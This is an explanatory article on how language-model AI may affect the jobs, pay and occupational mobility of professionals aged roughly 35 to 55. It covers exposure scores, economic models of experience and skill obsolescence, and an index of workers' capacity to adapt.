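# AI and mid-career professionals: the risk of job loss and why changing occupation is harder after forty

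## Mid-career professionals, exposed work and changes of occupation

Mid-career professionals are people of roughly 35 to 55 in occupations that take years of study or practice, such as programming, accounting, editing, financial analysis and management. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code) have been able to do a growing part of this work. Economists disagree about how this will affect mid-career professionals. Experience may protect a worker if the software handles the routine part of the job and leaves the judgement to people. It may also leave the worker with a salary the employer would like to save and skills that other occupations do not pay for. A third possibility is that most of these people have enough savings and general ability to move to other work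 without much harm.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, so that technology changes an occupation by changing its tasks. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, summarise three effects from this research, which began with a 2003 paper on computers by David Autor and colleagues. First, a machine can take over tasks that people did, which economists call the displacement effect, though it doesn't necessarily lead to job losses. Second, it can make the remaining work more productive and so increase the amount customers want to buy. Third, it can create new tasks that people do better than machines. The balance of these effects determines whether an occupation ends up with more workers or fewer.

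Employers can respond to generative AI by advertising a different mix of jobs or by changing the tasks in comparable jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses job postings to separate these two responses. A fifty-year-old accountant may therefore keep the same title and employer and still find that the work has changed.

Editors are a good example of an occupation in which a language model is more useful for some tasks than for others. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations, lists 22 tasks for them. Editors correct spelling and punctuation, verify facts and rewrite copy to make it readable. They also supervise reporters, decide which manuscripts to accept, hire writers and negotiate contracts and royalties.

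### How researchers build an exposure score

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most cited scores date from 2023, when a team led from OpenAI asked, for each work activity in the database, whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 each answered. A task gets the label E0 if the answer is no, E1 if a general chatbot is enough, E2 if the saving would need extra software built around the model, and E3 if it would need the model to handle images. The editor's task of correcting spelling, punctuation and syntax gets the label E1, according to Singulariki's *Read copy or proof to detect and correct errors*, a web page that restates the 2023 data.

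Researchers calculate an occupation's score by turning each task's label into a number and averaging the numbers. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) follow the 2023 convention, in which E0 counts as 0, E1 as 1, and E2 and E3 as one half. They multiply each number by the share of working time the task takes up and add the results.

An imaginary editor spends a fifth of the week on proofreading (E1), two fifths on checking and rewriting (E2), and two fifths on hiring, negotiating and meetings (E0). AI could halve the time spent on the E2 tasks, but only with access to the publisher's own archive. The editor's score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. It would be 0.6 if the E2 tasks counted in full and 0.2 if they counted as zero.

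Mouchel and colleagues varied that weight of one half and recalculated how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 labels. The total was 5.5 million with no credit for software that nobody has built yet, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which weight to use, because it is a decision about how much unrealised potential to count today.

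An occupation's exposure also depends on how much time its exposed tasks take. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) reports that 37% of the tasks of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, are highly exposed, but that those tasks fill an estimated 89% of their time. Weighting tasks by time lowers the measured exposure of forest and conservation workers, because their exposed tasks are mostly small pieces of record-keeping.

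*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) raises two further problems. The 2023 scores describe what GPT-4 could do, and later studies still use them although models have improved a good deal since. When other researchers applied the same rules with three newer models as raters, the average score differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores also leave out what a list of tasks cannot capture, such as tacit knowledge (what people learn only by doing the work), trust and the way one task affects the next. The newer models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Many professionals move into supervision as they gain experience, so the scores are probably least reliable for many mid-career professionals.

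The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* finds that average exposure to AI differs little by age, with workers near retirement in jobs just as exposed as those of people in mid-career.

### Why a high score can mean more work or less

The Boston brief also uses the example of an editor to show why exposure alone does not determine what happens to employment. Software can correct grammar, check figures and judge readability, which suggests publishers will need fewer editors. But it is worse at developing story ideas for a particular audience. If automated checking lets each editor develop many more stories, publishers might want more editors, provided the editors adopt the tools.

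Total editing hours then depend on how much more editing customers buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose AI cuts the editing hours per article by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5 (leaving off the minus sign), customers buy 15% more articles, and total editing hours rise by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 5% more, and hours fall by 5.5%. In this example, hours stay the same when the elasticity is a little above 1.

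In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) estimates such elasticities for more than 900 US occupations. Firefighters rank among the least elastic and software developers among the most. Editors are "somewhat elastic", so it is uncertain whether they would gain or lose. Richmond obtained these estimates by asking one of OpenAI's own models how demand would respond, and calls them only rough indicators. Richmond also considers whether law, personal trust or physical presence keeps a human in the job. Court reporters, who make the official record of a trial, have one of the highest exposure scores, but in most US jurisdictions a person must still certify the transcript. Combining exposure, human necessity and elasticity, Richmond places 18% of jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term and 12% among those that could grow. Another 24% may lose some workers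 as their tasks change, and 46% should see less immediate change.

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues plotted occupations' AI exposure scores against the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Among occupations with similar scores, projected changes in employment ranged from a loss of about 40% to a gain of about 40%.

Comparing editors with proofreaders shows how much an occupation's other tasks matter when one task is highly exposed to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives proofreaders and copy markers an exposure score of 0.955 out of 1, above computer programmers at 0.941. A proofreader's whole job is roughly one of an editor's tasks. Even so, the number of US editors, 105,000 in 2025, is officially projected to fall by at least 1% by 2035. In the survey behind *Future of Work with AI Agents*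 (2025), editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly wanted human involvement to remain essential. Publishers under pressure to cut costs may not share that preference.

### Fewer hires, displacement, leaving work and changing occupation

If a publisher comes to need less editing, four different things can happen, and news reports often call them all "job losses".

If publishers stop replacing editors who leave, the occupation shrinks without anyone losing a job. The supplement to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* reproduces the US government's 2020 projections for computer programmers, in which employment falls by 10%, or 18,300 jobs, over ten years. The projections also include about 9,700 openings a year, all to replace people who had retired or moved to other work. With that much turnover, employers could cut a tenth of an occupation without dismissing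 anyone. Reduced hiring hurts everyone who is applying, including new graduates and a 48-year-old editor whose employer has just closed.

Displacement means losing a job because the employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. It does not include being fired for poor work or resigning.

An editor can also leave the labour force, meaning they neither have a job nor look for one. Official unemployment figures don't count such people, so the unemployment rate among older workers can be low even when many have retired early. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College points out that some of these exits may be voluntary, because a person near retirement may prefer to stop working rather than learn a new way of doing the job.

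Last, the editor can switch occupation. Shniper (2005), an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, distinguishes this from changing employers. An editor who moves into the marketing department of the same publisher has switched occupation without losing a job. One who loses a job at a magazine and finds another editing job at a newspaper has been displaced without switching occupation. Payroll records may show that a firm employs fewer editors in their forties than it did, but that alone does not show which of these things happened to the editors no longer counted.

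### Switching becomes rarer with age

The best US figures on people who lose or leave a job and then find another come from *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers, 2023). The paper uses a large household survey to follow workers between 1983 and 2014 from one job, through at least a month of unemployment, to the next, and sorts the jobs into 21 broad groups. Survey coders often put the same job into different groups on two occasions, which made about a fifth of the people who had stayed in their occupation look like switchers. The paper estimates this error and removes it.

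After the correction, 44.5% of the unemployed came back to work in a different occupational group. The share was 52.6% among those aged 20 to 30 and 39.7% among those aged 35 to 55. Both age groups switch more the longer they are out of work, but at much the same pace, so the gap hardly closes. Small specialised professions such as engineering, architecture and medicine have lower switching rates than most.

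The four-in-ten figure covers people who had already left a job. Switching is far less common among people in work. Shniper found that 7.25% of those with a job in both January 2003 and January 2004 had changed occupation in between. In the same data, the share was 27.1% among those aged 16 to 19 and 1.6% among those aged 65 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational mobility and age* (2006).

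Song and colleagues used more recent data, from 2018 to 2024, and looked only at occupations with exposure above 0.5. Their sample includes everyone who worked in the previous year, whether or not they lost a job. About 10% switched occupation each year. The age breakdown in their supplement implies a rate of about 12.9% for workers aged 15 to 35, 8.6% for those aged 36 to 56 and 8.2% for those aged 56 to 65. In these occupations, most of the drop comes before the late thirties, and the rate falls very little after that.

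Rates like these depend heavily on how finely the researcher divides occupations. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that 64% of Americans who changed jobs also changed occupation. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job mobility continues to decline into 2025* found that 62% of job changers stayed in the same occupation, and 82% of professionals did. But the Australian figures treat "Professionals" as a single group, so a lawyer who becomes a teacher is counted as staying in the same occupation. Comparing ages within one study is much safer than comparing rates between studies.

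A low rate of occupational change at 50 can be a good sign. The Bureau of Labor Statistics interprets its figures as showing that older people gain less by changing because they have put more time into training and experience, while young people have less to lose by experimenting. Someone who found an occupation they liked by 32, after trying two others, has little reason to change again.

The same number can also come from people who want to change occupation but cannot, or who are waiting. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers find that even after a year of unemployment, about 45% of workers return to their old occupation. They explain this with a model in which changing occupation is costly and prospects in the old one may recover, so waiting can be sensible. But if AI has permanently reduced demand for an occupation, workers gain nothing by waiting, and mobility rates from before 2022 cannot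 show how many would make that mistake.

### Why forty

Forty is the usual dividing line mainly because of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects American workers aged forty and over. A person therefore first counts as an older worker under federal law at forty.

The chance of changing occupation falls steeply in early adulthood and slowly after that, with no sharp drop at forty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has modelled the yearly chance that a worker moves to another occupation and found that age and education usually matter most. In its *Annual probability of occupational transfer, by age and sex*, the chance for an example male worker is 5.9% at ages 20 to 24, 2.5% at 35 to 39, 2.2% at 40 to 44 and 1.5% at 55 to 59. The figures for women are slightly lower and follow the same pattern.

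Few researchers divide their data at age forty. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers group everyone from 35 to 55 together. The Boston brief covers people aged 55 and over, and Manning and Aguirre use the share of workers aged 55 or older as their measure of age. A 42-year-old worker falls into only the first of these groups, and a finding about 58-year-olds, who may be considering retirement, may not apply to someone with 25 years of work ahead.

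## Two views of what experience is worth when AI does part of the work

A 42-year-old accountant usually earns more than a new graduate because employers pay for experience. Economists have made two arguments about whether this will continue. The first is that AI makes the judgement of senior staff more valuable. The second is that much of what senior staff know is specific to the tools they learned on, so a new tool lets newcomers overtake them.

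### The case that experience protects

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists use his point to separate codified knowledge, the rules and procedures that a manual can pass on, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience. A junior accountant can look up the rule on deducting a home office, but needs years of experience to know which client's claim looks wrong and how to raise it without losing the client. People also need tacit knowledge to apply the written rules, since no manual covers every situation.

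Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how one generation passes its expertise to the next. Everyone in the model is a novice first and an expert later. Outsiders can see how productive an expert is, but not how the expert works. Each product requires an expert's skill and a set of routine tasks. Machines can do some of these tasks, and do them better than novices, so the expert hires several novices for the rest. By working next to the expert, the novices pick up the expert's tacit knowledge and begin the next period with the expert's level of skill.

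Novices accept lower wages to train under the best experts because they will earn more later. They can't borrow to pay for this training, since lenders can't repossess knowledge, and wages can't go below zero. The very best experts therefore have more applicants than places. Ide compares this with elite professional firms, where junior associates accept very long hours for what they earn.

Suppose machines learn to do more of the routine tasks. Each expert then needs fewer novices for the same output, and total output rises at once because machines do the work better. Expertise becomes more valuable. The novices whom the leading experts let go find work with less skilled experts, who previously could not hire anyone at a profit, so experienced people some way below the top also gain.

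The losses fall first on the young and later on the whole economy. Some novices learn from weaker mentors and become weaker mentors themselves, which slows the spread of good practice even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. Ide shows that growth can fall, and the combined income of present and future generations can end up lower than if nobody had adopted the technology. The result reverses if machines save experts so much supervision time that the best of them take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the lower-growth outcome better.

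Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have studied the same bargain between one expert and one novice, first in 2017 and then in a 2025 paper on whether apprenticeships stay viable with AI. A contract can't guarantee the transfer of tacit knowledge, because nobody outside the pair can verify that it took place, and this can distort the training. AI adds another difficulty because the novice does routine work in exchange for training, and that work becomes less valuable to the expert as software gets better at it.

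In 2025, the economists Hosseini and Lichtinger called this pattern "seniority-biased technological change", meaning that a technology replaces the work of entry-level staff and complements expert judgement. Several studies of employment by age, including one based on ADP payroll records, find that juniors in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than their older colleagues.

On this account, a 45-year-old professional gains now because the routine part of the work gets cheaper, and will also have fewer rivals at 55 if firms train fewer juniors. But this assumes, as Ide does, that experts learn their trade once, when they are young, and their skill never goes out of date. The argument about generations of tools does not rest on this assumption.

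### The case that experience loses value

Vintage-specific skill is tied to one generation of tools or methods and loses value when the next arrives. An architect who was the quickest in the office at estimating building costs by hand had an advantage until estimating software came along. A graduate who had learned the software at college could then do the job as well or better, for less money. Theorists have worked with this idea since the early 1990s. It implies that the people with the most skill in the old technology have the most to lose from the new one.

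Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested this on American workers in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, revised 2025). They had GPT-4 read government descriptions of each occupation and classify its tasks as routine or non-routine, and it classified about 62% as routine. They then identified breakthrough patents, the 10% of patents that differ most from earlier ones while resembling later ones. They compared the wording of each breakthrough patent with that of each occupation's routine and non-routine tasks, and kept only the closest fifth of the matches.

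A patent that resembles an occupation's routine tasks counts as labour-saving for that occupation. A patent that resembles its non-routine tasks counts as labour-augmenting, meaning it should make workers more productive without replacing them. The same invention can be both. A method for copying DNA was labour-saving for laboratory technicians and labour-augmenting for biochemists, and an automated loan-processing system was both labour-saving and labour-augmenting for loan officers.

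Firms in different industries patent different things in different years, so two people in the same occupation can have different exposure at the same time. Kogan and colleagues used this variation to compare workers of similar age and earnings history. Their earnings figures come from Social Security records for 1981 to 2016, linked to a survey that gives each person's occupation. The sample has about 2.8 million yearly observations of people aged 25 to 55, with a median age of 41. Because the records follow each person, they include people who left the job as well as those who stayed.

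The table shows the estimated percentage change in a worker's earnings over the next five years. Each figure compares a worker with high exposure (the 90th percentile) with one at the median.

| Group | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| All incumbents | −2.06 | −1.31 |
| New entrants | +0.34 | +4.10 |
| Incumbents aged 25–35 | −2.15 | −0.04 |
| Incumbents aged 35–45 | −1.54 | −1.65 |
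| Incumbents aged 45–55 | −2.77 | −1.75 |
| Lowest-paid quarter in the same job | −2.14 | −0.89 |
| Highest-paid 5% in the same job | −2.58 | −4.64 |

*Source: Kogan and colleagues. The figures for entrants compare their pay with what similar incumbents earned before.*

Labour-saving technology hurt nearly everyone it affected by about the same amount at every age and pay level, and experience gave no protection. The effect on entrants is too small to distinguish from zero. When online shopping software began to replace the routine work of order clerks in the 1990s, their hourly pay fell by about 20% relative to that of other clerks.

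The figures for labour-augmenting technology are more surprising, because these inventions ought to help workers. Over ten years, high exposure raised the total wages that employers paid in an occupation by 9.1%, mostly through an 8.3% rise in employment. Average pay hardly changed. But people already in the occupation earned less than they would have without it, and the loss fell on those over 35 and on the best paid. It also fell mainly on white-collar workers, in services and in occupations that rely on cognitive skill.

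Incumbents' pay can fall in a growing occupation without lowering average pay, because the average also includes new entrants. If incumbents earn 1.3% less and entrants earn 4.1% more, average pay barely changes when entrants make up about a quarter of the workforce.

### Why the best-paid incumbents lose most

Kogan and colleagues explain these results with a model in which better tools affect a worker's pay because they change the price of the task and can make some of the worker's skill obsolete.

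The price effect depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, as with editing hours, and on how easily firms can replace a worker with a machine. For non-routine tasks, the estimated customer response is 1.21 and the estimated ease of replacement is 0.86. Pay for the task rises because the customer response is larger. For routine tasks, the ease of replacement is 1.70, and pay falls.

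The skill effect applies only to non-routine tasks. Every incumbent loses a little skill when the tools change. There is also some chance that a worker's skill is dealt afresh, as a random draw from the range of skill in the occupation. Someone near the top of that range will probably draw something worse, and someone near the bottom will probably draw something better. For an incumbent, leaving out the effects on the wider industry, this gives:

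change in pay ≈ exposure × [gain from better tools − average skill loss − ω × (log of own skill − average log skill)]

Kogan and colleagues estimate ω, which measures how strongly new tools reshuffle skill, at 0.011. Their other estimates imply that with one unit of exposure, workers gain about 3.1% from better tools but lose an average of 4.0% through reduced skill. A worker of typical skill is about 0.9% worse off. Someone with twice the typical skill loses about 0.8% more, for a total of 1.6% after rounding, while someone with half the typical skill ends up with almost no net change.

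For most people in their forties, the measured losses are small, averaging under 2% over five years, but a few people lose much more. Kogan and colleagues can't see why someone left an employer, so they count a departure within five years as job loss if the person's earnings growth was also in the bottom fifth. About 17% of the sample met both conditions, and their earnings over the following five years averaged about 60% less than before. High exposure to labour-augmenting technology raised the chance of such a loss by 1 percentage point for workers aged 45 to 55, 3.8 points for the best-paid 5%, and not at all for those aged 25 to 35. Job loss accounts for about three quarters of the fall in earnings among the best paid.

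One reason for caution is that the patent date shows when an invention appeared, and firms may have adopted it earlier or much later. Another is that inventors might aim at occupations that were already in trouble. To address the second problem, the team predicted each occupation's exposure from older breakthroughs in other fields of technology. The estimated average loss to incumbents from labour-augmenting technology was about the same (1.2%) but too imprecise to rule out zero, though the gaps by age and pay remained. One result does not fit this account well. The chance of going three years in a row without any wages rose by about half a percentage point for workers under 45, but by only about half as much for those aged 45 to 55.

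Two other findings should reassure some mid-career professionals. In occupations built mainly on dealing with people, neither sort of technology had much effect on earnings. And when an industry as a whole had more innovation, everybody in it tended to earn more, by about 2.5% over five years for each standard deviation of extra exposure. A worker whose own skills lost value could still earn more overall if the industry grew fast enough.

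The earnings records stop in 2016, before generative AI. In slides on the project, Kogan and colleagues apply a slightly different calibration of the model to AI, using GPT-4 to decide which tasks AI could replace or assist. For business and financial occupations over five years, they predict that earnings would fall 1.5% from automation, rise 7.7% from better tools and fall 9.6% from outdated skill, a net loss of 3.5%. Managers would lose 1.9%. Office and administrative workers would lose 8.7%, with automation accounting for a much larger share. These forecasts leave out the benefits of a more productive industry and rely on an older model's ratings of what AI can do. They suggest that AI threatens professionals' earnings less by doing their routine tasks than by changing how they do the rest.

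### What happens to pay when AI takes the drafting, or the judgement

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it leaves to workers. They assume that a worker who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones, and that anyone in an occupation must be able to do every task that remains. If a machine takes the easy tasks, only the hard ones remain, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes the hard tasks, many more people qualify and pay falls.

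Their main example is two clerical occupations that computers changed at the same time. Software took over the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, software took over the pricing and checking and left the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

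To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task is by the vocabulary in its description. A task scores high if the description contains words that are rare in ordinary English and closely tied to one field. They then tracked which tasks 303 occupations lost and gained over the four decades. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same research, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that an occupation's pay rises by 18% when its expertise rises by one standard deviation, and falls in proportion when its expertise drops.

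That figure can be applied to an example analyst who earns $100,000 and works 40 hours a week, 24 of them drafting reports and 16 deciding what the reports should conclude. If drafting has an expertise score of 0 and judgement a score of 1, measured in standard deviations, the job's average weighted by hours is 0.4. The example also assumes that the analyst fills any freed time with more of the remaining work.

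| What AI takes | Work left for people | Average expertise | Change in pay | New pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drafting and judgement | 0.4 | none | $100,000 |
| Drafting | Judgement | 1.0 | 0.6 × 18% = +10.8% | $110,800 |
| Judgement | Drafting | 0.0 | −0.4 × 18% = −7.2% | $92,800 |

The analyst's pay rises in the case where AI takes over more of the work. Drafting fills 60% of the week and judgement 40%, so an exposure score would rank the loss of drafting as more dangerous. That may well be right for the number of jobs, since Autor and Thompson find that occupations shrink when their expertise requirements rise and also when they lose tasks. When AI takes only the judgement, pay falls but more people can do the work.

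The same software can also have opposite effects on colleagues in one office. In Autor and Thompson's example, AI that writes standard code and fixes routine bugs takes over the easy part of a senior software engineer's job, leaving more time for design, but it takes over the most expert part of a junior's. They expect senior pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, perhaps with more people entering the field. For doctors, they expect something closer to the third row of the table. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners could earn more if the law lets them take on the work.

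The analyst may not get the extra $10,800, because Autor and Thompson measure the average pay of whoever holds the job at the time. There were half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and those who could do the bookkeeping but not the problem-solving had probably left the occupation. If an analyst of 50 is good at drafting and only fair at judgement, the higher pay will go to someone else. Kogan and colleagues, who tracked individuals, found that workers already in a job affected by labour-saving technology earned about 2% less over five years, even though the technology was replacing the routine part of their work.

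### The disagreement is about which tasks AI takes

The argument that experience protects workers depends on AI not doing work that requires tacit knowledge. In Ide's model, machines do only routine tasks. In Autor and Thompson's, automation starts with the least expert tasks and works upwards, but they chose that order to match their view of how technology advances, and they note that the model would allow any other order.

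They also give the best reason to doubt the order. Until recently a programmer had to spell out every step of a task, so computers couldn't do tasks that people could do but not explain. Modern AI learns from examples instead. A diagnostic system that learns from patient records, for instance, can discover that a variable matters even if older programs left it out. Autor and Thompson think AI can now pick up tacit knowledge, although it mostly can't explain that knowledge to people. If some of the experts' know-how is already in the software, we would expect novices to gain more than experts from AI tools, as some experiments have found.

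Who benefits from AI also depends on how independently it works. In work with Eduard Talamàs, Ide finds that AI mostly helps the least knowledgeable workers when it can't act on its own, and the most knowledgeable when it can. An experienced analyst could therefore lose ground to juniors who have a good assistant, then regain it once AI can do whole pieces of work under an expert's direction.

Kogan and colleagues' results add a further condition, because AI can change what good judgement involves even when it leaves the judgement to people. For example, the task may change from weighing evidence to spotting mistakes in a fluent AI-written report, and an experienced person who is very good at the first may be no better than a newcomer at the second.

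Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. A professional who is 42 in 2026 will not turn 65 until 2049. The value of their experience over those years depends on whether AI does only the drafting or eventually makes the judgements as well.

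## The view that most exposed professionals can adapt

An accountant whose experience loses value in accounting can still do well by moving to other work. Manning and Aguirre argue that many exposed professionals could manage such a move, because people in occupations with high AI exposure tend to have savings, live in big cities and have skills that other employers want. Their evidence is an adaptive capacity index covering 356 US occupations and 95.9% of the workforce. It ranks occupations by how well their workers could manage a job change if they were displaced, but does not predict who will be displaced.

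### What goes into the index

The index combines savings, local job density, age and skill transferability.

Manning and Aguirre measure savings as net liquid wealth, which is what a person owns, excluding the home, vehicles and any business, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances. They use the logarithm of each occupation's median, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 raises the score as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. Someone with savings can hold out for a suitable job instead of accepting the first offer. It is less clear that holding out leads to better pay. In one study they cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings gave people longer to search but made no real difference to their wages.

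The job density measure averages the number of workers per square mile across the areas where an occupation's workers live. An editor who loses a job in New York has far more employers within reach than one in rural Montana. But the measure counts jobs of every kind, so a city may rank as dense and still have few openings for editors.

An occupation scores lower when a larger share of its workers are 55 or older, because most studies find that older people have more trouble after displacement.

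### How far apart two occupations are

Skill transferability depends on skill distance. The O*NET database rates how important each skill and work activity is in each occupation. Economists treat these ratings as a vector (a list of numbers in a fixed order) and compare two occupations by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = sum of the products of matching ratings ÷ (length of first vector × length of second vector)

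The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings. Similarity runs from 0, for occupations with no skills in common, to 1, for occupations that use the same skills in the same proportions. Skill distance is 1 minus similarity.

Suppose there are only three skills: working with numbers, writing and operating equipment. An imaginary financial analyst is rated (4, 3, 1), a market researcher (3, 4, 1) and a machine technician (1, 2, 4).

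- Analyst and market researcher: (12 + 12 + 1) ÷ (√26 × √26) = 25 ÷ 26 = 0.96
- Analyst and technician: (4 + 6 + 4) ÷ (√26 × √21) = 14 ÷ 23.4 = 0.60

The analyst's skill distance is therefore 0.04 from market research and 0.40 from the technician's job.

The cosine compares the mix of skills and ignores their level. A job rated (2, 1.5, 0.5) needs half as much of each skill as the analyst's job, yet the similarity between them is exactly 1. A much more junior job can therefore count as a perfect match for an experienced worker. Research that Manning and Aguirre cite suggests such a move is costly. Displaced workers who went into jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who went into less demanding jobs never did.

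An occupation's transferability is its average similarity to the occupations a worker could move to. Manning and Aguirre weight each destination by its number of jobs, adjusted for the growth the government projects up to 2034. For example, an analyst might have only two possible destinations, market research with a similarity of 0.96 and technician work with a similarity of 0.60. If market research had 100,000 jobs and would grow by 10%, and technician work had 300,000 and would shrink by 10%, the analyst's transferability would be (110,000 × 0.96 + 270,000 × 0.60) ÷ 380,000 = 0.70.

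They express each component as a number of standard deviations above or below the workforce average, reverse the sign for age, and take the plain average of the four. They then rank the occupations. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

### Who scores well

*Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5 million (71%) of the 37.1 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter of the workforce are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the share would be about half. The correlation between the two is 0.502, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, combine high exposure with capacity in the bottom quarter. Most of them do clerical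 and administrative work, and about 86% are women.

Professional and managerial occupations average 0.73 on the index, and administrative support 0.36. But professionals are far from uniform, as these highly exposed occupations show:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 1.00 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 0.99 | 341,000 |
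| Public relations and fundraising managers | 54% | 0.96 | 113,000 |
| Tax preparers | 62% | 0.30 | 74,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 0.29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 0.24 | 469,000 |
| Property appraisers and assessors | 50% | 0.15 | 59,000 |

*Source: Manning and Aguirre.*

Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers fall in between. They have plenty of savings, but their skills are more specialised or they are older on average.

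These counts come from the January 2026 version of the paper, which GovAI, the institute where Manning and Aguirre work, still presents on its website. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, introduces the book in which the paper is a chapter and puts the vulnerable group at 7.2 million, a figure from an earlier draft. An undated abstract by Manning and Aguirre on the National Bureau of Economic Research website covers only 300 occupations and puts the group at 3.3 million. It also reports that 23.9 million of 34.7 million highly exposed workers (69%) have above-median capacity, so the main finding hardly changes, but the size of the vulnerable group is much less certain. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) repeats the analysis for 388 occupations, using public instead of commercial data on job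 density, and finds a correlation of 0.474.

Skills contribute little to this result, however. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. The share of workers aged 55 or over also rises slightly with exposure (0.15), which lowers capacity. A rough calculation from these figures and the correlations among the four components suggests that the overall correlation would still be about 0.50 without skill transferability. Exposed professionals rank high mainly because they have savings and live near many employers. Those advantages help them through a long job search, but don't mean that another occupation will pay for their skills.

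### What happened when occupations shrank in Sweden

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, measured how people fared when their occupations shrank. They used the US government's occupational handbooks of 1986 and 2018 to identify occupations in which American employment had fallen by at least 25% since the mid-1980s. They then used Swedish population records to find the people who held those jobs in 1985 and add up their earnings from 1986 to 2013. They compared these workers with people of the same sex, age, education, income and region whose occupations had not declined. The two groups also proved similar in cognitive test results, parental backgrounds and earnings before 1985.

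In Sweden, employment in the same occupations ended up roughly 18% to 33% lower than if it had grown as fast as in other occupations. Yet people who had worked in them lost only about 5% of their total earnings over the 28 years, or about 2% compared with people in similar occupations and industries. These losses equal about seven to seventeen months' pay. Edin and colleagues regard these estimates as an upper limit, because the comparison group probably gained from the same technology.

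Many people avoided larger losses by changing occupation. Those who started in a declining occupation were much less likely to still be in it in 2013. Employers can also shrink an occupation without displacing many people, which Edin and colleagues think is one reason the average loss was smaller than studies of mass layoffs usually find.

The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8% to 11%, or two to three years' pay. A simple model of job choice, in which typists could freely become cashiers, predicts instead that the best typists would lose most, because few of them would be equally good cashiers. Edin and colleagues explain the actual pattern by supposing that moving is easier for someone who will be good at the new job, perhaps because that person finds one sooner. Employers also displace some workers, and in this model low earners leave a declining occupation only when displaced,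 while high earners leave regardless.

Kogan and colleagues found almost the reverse with labour-augmenting technology: the best-paid incumbents lost most. Both results can hold, because the Swedish study concerns occupations that shrank and the American one concerns occupations that mostly grew while their tools changed. A highly paid analyst in a shrinking occupation might cope well by leaving early. In a growing one, the analyst has less reason to leave and may not notice the loss until later.

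The Swedish result is reassuring mainly for people who are young when their occupation starts to decline. Workers in the main sample were of prime working age from the mid-1980s until 2013, so they were at most in their mid-thirties at the start and had nearly three decades to recover. Occupational decline led workers who were already middle-aged in 1985 to retire slightly earlier.

Sweden had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining, which may have limited the losses. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though with noisier data. Losses in Sweden were worse during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008.

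### One score for everyone in an occupation

Manning and Aguirre score occupations, but two people in the same occupation can have very different prospects. They and their co-authors give the example of computer network architects, who score 0.99. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries is probably better placed than a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller city.

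The problem is worse for people in mid-career. A 30-year-old and a 48-year-old count the same in their occupation's age score, because neither has reached 55. The index also doesn't reflect that the 48-year-old may have more savings than the occupation's median worker, along with a mortgage and narrower experience.

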